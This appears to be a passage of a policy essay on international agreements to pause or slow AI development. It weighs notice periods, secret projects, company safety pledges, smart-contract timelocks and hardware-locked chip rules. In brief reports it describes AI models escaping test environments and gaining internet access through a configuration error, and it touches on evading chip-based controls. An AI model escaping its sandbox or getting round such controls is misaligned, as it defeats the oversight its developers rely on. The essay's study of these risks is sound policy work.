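| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
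| Nothing (no provision for ending) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the "medium" accuracy for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke writes that a quiet period under the limits is far from showing that development without them would be safe. Relying on an absence of incidents also gives a government that wants to keep the limits a reason to cause an incident. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a staged one would not stand out.

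A fixed end date scores low on accuracy because it does not depend on what researchers have learned. Developers can also prepare for it. If they expect the agreement to lapse in month 60, they can spend the last year buying chips, collecting data and planning training runs to start in month 61. The cap on training does not cover these preparations. Finke says the parties might have to amend the limits to cover them, which would make the limits harder to enforce. Companies and lobbies would also know when to press governments not to renew.

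An agreement that ends on a finding needs no end date, but companies would then work towards the finding. Finke expects those with money at stake to try to satisfy the wording of the condition whether or not AI has become safer. He describes an experiment in which testers spent a combined 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. If an agreement had depended on the first result, inspectors would have certified the system and learned within a week that they were wrong.

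A council of experts could use judgement instead of a fixed test. The parties might ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and end the agreement once the limits made little difference to that risk. But governments may weigh the dangers differently. One might worry most about mass unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and neither would want a council to decide for it. Finke suggests that the new organisation propose the conditions and the governments approve them. That keeps governments in charge but restores the deadlock the council was supposed to prevent.

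All three drafts tie the end of the limits mainly to safety. MIRI's draft keeps the limits until there is a way to control superintelligence, and Plan A keeps them until there is confidence that AI does what people intend. Finke's conditions for ending them must address rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval. The expiry condition depends instead on whether breaking away is still advantageous, and safety knowledge can increase that advantage. An expert council might declare superintelligence controllable just when being the first to control it would be most valuable.

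Plan A is the only one of the three that deals with this directly. Before anyone builds superintelligence, governments would give AI they had found trustworthy the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to run ordinary policy. Neither country could then use a lead to seize control by force. This would remove the need for a promise between governments, but they would have to hand over more power than any arms treaty has ever required, at about the same time as their rival.

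### Hidden chips and lost leads

Critics of Plan A have focused on secret projects. Plan A estimates that inspectors would locate 98.5% of existing chips. One of its authors estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, and that an American one could probably do about the same. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%.

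Even if the world was only about a year from superintelligence at the time of the deal, a hidden project could need more than ten years to get there, mainly because it would have much less compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a project with 0.5% of the world's chips would take about 14 years to do a year of the whole world's research, and one with 1.5% would take about eight. These estimates leave out the help a project would get from its own improving AI.

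It also leaves out what the secret project could learn from others. Plan A would have companies publish their training code and algorithms so that outsiders can judge whether AI is safe. The same co-author estimates that 38% of all progress would then leak in a form a secret project could use, and 90% of safety-relevant information would reach the wider world. If only vetted auditors saw the code and published filtered reports, those shares would fall to 24% and 40%, and under strict secrecy to 7% and zero. Openness therefore improves the decision about when to lift the limits but makes cheating easier while they are in force.

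A clever discovery could matter more than a steady leak. A reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked how the forecast allowed for a secret project that rushed to a brain-like design. The reply was that sudden leaps to designs that need far less compute than frontier systems seem to be rare. That is a fair reading of the past, but the argument gets weaker the longer the deal lasts. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one person proposed that the two governments restrict publication and post researchers in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then be the first to know of any efficient method, and each could run it without the other finding out.

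Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A holds software back from about 2030 while total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the square-root rule, research that would take a year with 2030's compute would take about five weeks with 2033's and less than four days with 2040's. No real laboratory could work that fast, but a deal that collapsed in its eighth year would still start a much faster race than the one it stopped. Plan A accepts this danger and relies on destroying the data centres. It favours the extra compute because developers could then choose safer but less efficient methods, and because inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas.

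Another drawback is that an agreement holding both countries to the same ceiling would end the American lead, since China could reach the ceiling and the United States could not go beyond it. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China would gain on net by slowing everyone else while it speeds up, because it trails in AI models and hardware. Astral Codex Ten, which supports an agreement, also thinks an enforced tie would suit China, and counts that as a reason to expect China to sign. Both expect the United States to lose its lead, but they disagree on whether safety is worth that loss.

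A tie also makes the remaining years harder to police because, as in Gan's model, any secret progress by one of two level rivals immediately puts it ahead. Plan A relies on better lie detectors and monitoring to make both sides confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. If these tools arrive late, the two countries would spend the riskiest years with equal programmes and imperfect inspections.

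The strongest argument for staying in the deal is economic. *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that American output in the scenario grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, but suggests that 30% to 60% is more likely. At 80%, the economy would be about 34 times as large after six years. These gains would increase as the deal went on, unlike the savings in the earlier example of a short agreement, so a government would have more to lose each year by breaking it. But the compute that produces the gains also makes a breakout faster. In the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman rejects the plan's claim to need no trust, pointing out that monitoring can show that a state has broken an obligation but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting one as technology, leaders and relative power change. Inspections alone therefore don't solve Fearon's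 commitment problem.

### Who decides when to move on

Plan A needs many decisions that a fixed term would avoid. The two countries have to agree each time they raise the ceiling, then agree to stop, and finally agree to restart. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum essay, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what each other's chips are doing but gives no procedure for making decisions. Without one, nobody can say how long the revision delay would be. *Five counterintuitive insights* partly answers this objection by suggesting that domestic regulators could negotiate until the two countries' rules matched, since each government could see the other's rules. That would work when both want to move at the same speed, but it wouldn't settle whose view should prevail if one thinks a new system is safe and the other doesn't.

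Some fear that nobody would ever lift a pause. People blame officials who allow a disaster, but few notice the benefits that a cautious official delays. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades, and many countries have kept strict rules on nuclear power for as long. The risk is greatest with MIRI's draft, which continues until the parties agree otherwise, and least with Finke's, which ends if they fail to agree.

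*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by contrast, rejects a complete and permanent pause because it would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and because a secret project would have a better chance the longer the pause lasted. One of the plan's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, an agreement would have a 62% chance of surviving Finke's seven years and a one-in-eight chance of surviving 30.

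Assuming a constant risk of failure is probably too pessimistic for long agreements. The same team has put the chance of failure in the first five years at 35% to 40%, which implies that a deal still standing after five years has about a 20% chance of failing in the next five. If that lower risk continued, one deal in five would last 30 years. The cloning bans are consistent with the collapsed arms treaties because countries easily keep a ban on an activity that gains them little, but AI has more in common with weapons than with cloning.

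Finke's five-year term is more than three times as long as the pause that Gan's test found could be sustained, but Finke's cap is looser because it lets algorithms improve. The term looks too short beside the estimates for two powers that develop AI at half speed, which were 43 months from the start of an 18-month takeoff and 86 months from the start of a 36-month one. Five years would cover the first but not the second, and seven years, with the extension, would still be two months too short for the second. If takeoff began three years after signing, five years would cover neither.

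Others want far longer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that tight limits on compute, with algorithms left to improve slowly, could by themselves provide 15 to 30 years. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues, however, that five well-used years can be better than ten poorly used ones. In a good slowdown, developers study AI close to the dangerous kind, use it for safety research and accept less efficient methods where they are safer. The paper gives a well-run ten-year Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future, a crude ten-year cap on compute 50%, and no slowdown 20%. These are the personal guesses of a co-author of the plan, who has reason to be hopeful about it, but they are still informative. On these figures, how a slowdown is run matters even more than whether there is one.

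### The drafts against the three conditions

| Draft | Detection: can the others answer a secret breakout in time? | Exit: can they answer an open departure in time? | Expiry: has the prize gone when the limits end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Likely while training needs thousands of chips; doubtful if better algorithms need few | Yes, if the leaver cooperates for the full 12 months | Untested, because the limits have no end date |
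| Finke | Depends on inspections agreed separately | Yes, if the others may restart when notice is given | Not assured; the limits can end in year 5 or 7 with the prize intact |
| Plan A | For about a decade, if few chips are hidden and no leap in design occurs | Yes, if both sides destroy their data centres | Only if governments can trust AI with control by the restart |

Each entry in the exit column depends on what a state does after it decides to leave. A state that wants to build superintelligence has little reason to spend 12 months proving that it can't, or to blow up its own data centres, and it could stop cooperating, as Russia did with New START. Finke's version requires the least from the departing state, since the other states could protect themselves by restarting AI development. But restarting would also bring back the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

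## How long it takes to change company policies, smart contracts and chip rules

A treaty's notice period protects the other parties only if the departing government waits for it to end, and nothing in the treaty can force it to wait. For other kinds of commitments, the delay before a change takes effect ranges from none to several months, and some delays are enforced automatically. A company can rewrite its safety policy in a day. Some financial smart contracts cannot carry out a change until days after the vote that approved it. Engineers have also designed, but not yet built, AI chips whose rules would change only when several governments signed.

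### Company promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that if it slowed down while others did not, it would fall behind and less careful developers would take the lead. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

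The new promise depends on who is ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead". The company also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

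These conditions resemble the game between A and B, in which holding back makes sense only if the other side does too. They also apply to the leading developer, whose breakout a rival would have most reason to fear. But the promise can last no longer than the lead, and Amodei says in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

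The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning and the revision delay can be zero. The pledge to pause had been in place for 29 months before it changed.

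*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means that a rival could never have treated the pledge as a reason to hold back.

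Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, four of them dated February 2026 or later. The first lasted almost 13 months, while versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 lasted 37, 27 and 27 days. Two weeks before it dropped the pledge, the company wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which would have triggered further requirements. Anthropic does not connect the two events. But a company has most reason to revise a promise just before the promise starts to restrict it, and a delay of even a few months before changes took effect would have made that harder.

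A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the conditions don't cover, but this wording doesn't oblige it to pause.

### What the pauses of 2026 bound

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, though no pledge required it. OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason, which was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks.

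OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, fixed what they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, came out on 23 October, so anyone relying on it to learn that training had resumed would have been 22 days late, twice the length of the pause. Earlier in the year, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI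 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic followed on 30 November by moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

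In each case the company decided what to stop, for how long, and whether the reason for stopping had gone away. None of the pauses bound a competitor, and the company could have ended its own pause at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to formalise Anthropic's steps over time and proposes a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

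The pauses are better evidence about how quickly companies can stop and restart than about commitment. A company can stop within a day, and OpenAI needed at most 11 days to repair its systems and restart. After a short stop, when the staff and chips are still in place, the restart time *r* may therefore be days rather than the four months assumed in the imagined agreement between A and B.

### Timelocks on smart contracts

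A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and no single one controls. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that automatically carries out agreed terms, for example by lending money against collateral. Some of these programs hold hundreds of millions of dollars, and people who hold a certain token vote on how to change them. Anyone who gathers enough votes could change the program to pay themselves all the money. Many contracts therefore include a timelock, a required delay between a vote and the change it approves.

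Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, has a timelock, which is code that delays changes by at least two days. Including the review period and three days of voting that come first, a change takes about a week. Users who dislike a change can withdraw their money during the delay. Unlike a government that can skip a notice period, the winners of the vote cannot skip the delay, because the program will not run the change any earlier.

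In July 2024 a group led by an investor known as Humpy narrowly won a vote to move 499,000 Compound tokens, worth about $24 million, into a fund it had designed. Opponents called it an attack. They used the two-day timelock to negotiate, and the group withdrew the proposal in return for a plan to pay token holders part of Compound's income. Two days were enough because the opponents were already watching and could respond without building anything.

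Beanstalk, another financial program on Ethereum, lost about $182 million in April 2022. Its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal once it had been public for 24 hours. An attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker and waited a day. Then, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which must be repaid within the same transaction, used the money to get more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal and emptied the program. The attacker kept roughly $80 million.

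The one-day wait was too short for anyone to notice the proposal, understand it and act. It also came at the wrong time, before the vote, when the proposal looked like one more suggestion from a stranger with no support. There was no wait between the vote and the transfer. A timelock there would have warned Beanstalk's users much more clearly, since a proposal to take their money would already have passed. An agreement would have the same gap if it required a government to give notice of its *intention* to leave but let it leave as soon as it made the final decision.

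### Chip rules that need several signatures

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a small extra processor inside a tamper-proof casing. The processor would check each computation against a set of rules. For example, it might block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

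Changing the rules would require a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, from every member of a small group of governments called approvers. No government acting alone could loosen the rules on its own chips. A government that made its own chips could go back to making them without the extra processor, but the others would have time to react while it did so.

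Each version of the rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip with expired rules would shut down until its owner installed new ones. This would stop owners from keeping an old, looser version indefinitely. But a disagreement over the next version could then shut down every chip at once, so a majority of the approvers could extend the current version.

With three approvers, any two can refuse to extend the rules and make demands on the third. With two, such as Washington and Beijing, a majority means both, so either could shut down both countries' data centres by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a single signature extend the rules, but a government could then agree to a stricter version in public, secretly extend the old one, and run it in a few of its own data centres. Their remedies are to have chips report which version they are running and to number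 the signatures so that nobody can sign two conflicting versions.

Under a licence-to-operate scheme, each chip would need a signed licence from any one of several governments, so they could shut a user down only if they all refused to license its chips. If a government claimed that some of its chips had gone missing, the others could demand proof that nobody was renewing those chips' licences.

None of this exists yet, and governments would have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one finished chip in a thousand. The chance that the sample would include at least one doctored chip is about 10% if someone doctored 100 chips, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Frontier training needs thousands of chips, so inspectors would probably discover a breach large enough for a training run, but a thief might need only one doctored chip to copy a powerful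 model out of the system.

The authors also doubt that locked chips are the most stable arrangement. They compare them with chips that merely report what they have been doing, under an agreement that either government can stop observing at any time. Leaving is easier, but so is the reply, because the other side's chips aren't locked either. In their model, an agreement holds as long as

*U* × (1 − *P*) × *W* < 1

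where *U* is the value of winning the race relative to keeping the agreement, *P* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *W* is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins. If *U* is 1.5 and *P* is 10%, the agreement holds as long as *W* is below 74%. If *U* is 2, *W* has to be below 56%, which is not much better than an even race. The true limits are probably lower, because the model assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe.

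Aarne and Petrie expect *W* to stay fairly close to one half if chips only report. With locked chips, a government could raise *W* by secretly finding a way around the locks, because its rival's chips would still be locked and the government could refuse to sign the update that would free them. They therefore think reporting alone is likely to be more stable, unless breaking the rules briefly could bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. In that case, an agreement based on reporting would be unstable, and locks would be better.

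They do not currently find that exception plausible, because with near-real-time reporting the breach would have to succeed within hours, perhaps. Even the shortest breakout time estimated earlier, for a power that cheats halfway through takeoff, was about three weeks. But near-real-time reporting is a demanding assumption. If inspectors need a month to be sure that something is wrong, a three-week breach is short enough to succeed first.

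### How long a delay has to be

The exit condition for a pause assumed that a rival grasps what is happening on the day a party announces its departure. Beanstalk's users had a day's notice and didn't react, and the announcement of OpenAI's restart came three weeks late. So the time it takes to notice a change has to go into the calculation even when nobody is hiding it. The delay before a change takes effect must then satisfy

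*n* > *d* + *r* − *b*′

where *d* is the time the rival needs to notice the change and understand it, *r* is the time it needs to restart, and *b*′ is the breakout time that remains for a party that has used the delay to prepare.

Suppose B announces that it will leave its agreement with A. A's government needs one month to confirm that B is serious and decide how to respond, then four months to restart. B has prepared, so it needs three months to restart once the agreement no longer binds it. For A to restart no later than B, the agreement must bind B for at least 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 months after the announcement. The table counts months from B's announcement.

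| Delay | B gains a decisive advantage | A is ready to deny it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in a company policy | 3.0 | 5.0 | A is 2 months late |
| 2 days, as in Compound's timelock | 3.1 | 5.0 | A is almost 2 months late |
| 3 months, as in New START | 6.0 | 5.0 | A has a month to spare |

If B's breakout time were 12 months, A would be ready in time with no delay. This may be the case before takeoff, when even a company policy that can change overnight would not give anyone a decisive head start. Halfway through an 18-month takeoff, with compute still growing, the estimated breakout time was 1.3 months. The minimum delay would then be 3.7 months, and New START's notice period would be about three weeks too short.

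The minimum delay stops rising at five months, because breakout time cannot fall below zero. On these numbers, a delay of *d* + *r* is long enough however fast takeoff goes. This helps negotiators because breakout time is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate and the only one that depends on AI that nobody has built. A government can rehearse its own restart to time it, and can shorten *d* by insisting that a notice be public, specific and final.

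Slowing down instead of pausing can also reduce restart time. The forum essay *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that companies agree on a minimum interval between frontier releases, starting at two weeks and growing by two weeks after each release until it reaches perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. No company stops development, so if one cheats, the others can shorten their intervals without having to restart. Public release dates are easy to check, but a company could keep training and using better models internally, and during takeoff internal use is what would speed up research.

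This assumes, as the exit condition did, that A may restart while B waits. An agreement that relies on locked chips would therefore have to unlock A's chips as soon as B gave notice.

### When the delay traps the victim

Secret cheating limits how long the delay can be. Suppose B cheats secretly, A's inspectors need three months to find out, and A can leave the agreement only after the same delay that would apply to B. A then needs three months for detection, *n* months of waiting and four months to restart, all within B's breakout time. If that is 12 months, *n* must be less than five. Open departures require a delay of at least two months, so the delay must be between two and five months.

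After a year of compliance in Gan's model, the follower needs 8.6 months to catch up, down from 12. The longest safe delay is then 8.6 − 3 − 4 = 1.6 months, which is already shorter than the two-month minimum, so no single delay would protect A both from a rival that leaves openly and from one that cheats.

An agreement can avoid this by releasing the victim at once. The release would have to depend on a finding by inspectors, because if an accusation were enough, a government that wanted to leave quickly would accuse its rival of cheating and skip the delay. The time inspectors take to agree on a finding counts as part of *d*. If changing the chips' rules requires every approver's signature, the drafters would also have to give the inspectors a key that works without the cheat's signature, because the cheat would refuse to approve the release.

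### Tightening at once and relaxing slowly

A stricter limit gives nobody a head start, so it doesn't need a delay. In Compound, for example, an official called the pause guardian can immediately stop new deposits and borrowing, but only a vote followed by the timelock can restart them. The guardian cannot stop users from withdrawing their money, so an instant stop cannot trap their funds.

The proposed chip rules would have the opposite effect. Once every approver had signed a looser version, owners would install it immediately because they benefit from it. If the approvers signed a stricter version, an owner could keep the old one until it expired, up to three months later. Aarne and Petrie note that one state might hold back its updates until the others had installed theirs, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. One-month lifetimes would reduce the lag, but the rules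 would need renewing 12 times a year instead of four, and someone could refuse each time. The chips need an internal clock anyway to enforce the expiry date, and the same clock could keep a looser version from taking effect before a set date.

It isn't always obvious whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could make the policy stricter for some models and looser for others. The ambiguity is worse between governments. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group with enough votes could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country. Such a rule would formally be a tightening, but it would give the other countries a lead. Instant tightening is therefore safe only if it affects all parties equally, or if each party can impose it only on itself.

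False alarms are the other weakness. If any party can immediately stop everyone's development and restarting takes three months, one false alarm a year halts everyone's work for a quarter of the year. A government that is behind and wants to catch up outside the agreement's limits might be willing to cause one.

### Counting the delay in compute

AI progresses much more in a month during takeoff than in a month before it, so a rule can count compute instead of time. The first version of Anthropic's policy set a three-month limit between rounds of tests, but the company reported that it had finished one round three days late and that the deadline had led to rushed testing. From October 2024 until the rewrite of February 2026, the policy called for a full round of tests whenever a model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth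 of other improvements. In the rewrite, version 3.0, the company instead promises a risk report every three to six months. Counting compute makes sense for tests because they should come more often when progress speeds up.

A notice period needs to be set in calendar time rather than compute. Suppose an agreement requires a party that leaves to wait until it has used as much compute as it could have used in five months at the time of signing. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the wait falls to less than seven weeks for a party that leaves after one year and less than two weeks after two years, shrinking just as breakout time does.

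More compute speeds up part of the rival's response. In the earlier example, training runs took up three and a half of the four months that A needed to restart. If A's compute has quadrupled in a year and the runs are the same size, they take a little under a month. Deciding and preparing still take a month and a half together, so the longest delay A could need falls from five months to about two and a half. If B also has more compute, A may have to train something larger to keep up, and its runs would then take as long as before.

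A workable rule for leaving would set a fixed number of weeks for people to notice and decide, then add the time the other side needs to use a stated amount of compute. It should count the other side's compute because the side that is leaving could otherwise shorten the wait by running pointless calculations. The other side could prolong the wait by keeping its chips idle, so the rule would also need an upper limit in months.

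Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research. If each generation of models takes six months, the wait adds about 8% to the cycle. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the wait would add almost 50%. A fixed wait therefore acts as a speed limit on a takeoff, slowing it more the faster it goes. However, Anthropic can shorten the wait without notice.

### The cost of not being able to change

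A required delay before changes also slows the correction of mistakes. In September 2021, an update that Compound's voters had approved contained an error that paid some users far too many tokens. The founder, Robert Leshner, estimated that up to 280,000 tokens, worth about $80 million, were at risk. Nobody could switch the payments off, and a correction had to go through the same seven-day procedure as any other change. A few days later, before a fix could take effect, someone triggered a routine function that moved another 202,000 tokens into the faulty program.

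Rules about AI will contain more errors than rules about lending, because the people writing them have to describe technology that its own developers do not fully understand. If a definition goes out of date once a year and everyone immediately agrees on the correction, a five-month delay still leaves the wrong definition in force 42% of the time. Anthropic published a clearer definition of its threshold for automated AI research on 2 April 2026, 37 days after readers first saw the ambiguous one. Under a five-month delay, the clearer version would have taken effect in September. Corrections that all parties accept should therefore skip the delay, which exists to protect parties who object. Two governments can easily arrange this, but Aarne and Petrie expect agreement on new rules to get slower as the number of approvers grows. Because each approver has a veto, the one most tolerant of risk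 would also decide how strict the rules could be.

Software flaws need even faster fixes. Aarne and Petrie would have the first versions of the chip rules expire after only about a month, so that patches reach every chip quickly, and would lengthen that period once the system is stable. If a flaw lets one side escape its limits, the other side needs the patch at once, but a side that is cheating would refuse to sign it.

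Threats from outside the agreement put the tightest limit on the delay. If an outsider can catch up in four months, signatories who need five months to free themselves will lose their lead first. This is the conflict between Finke's short notice and MIRI's long one. When a company binds itself alone, all its competitors are outsiders. If Anthropic's nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic could drop a pledge only after five months' notice, the competitor would catch up two months before Anthropic was free to respond. Anthropic's wish to keep its revision delay at zero is therefore understandable, since none of its competitors has accepted a delay.
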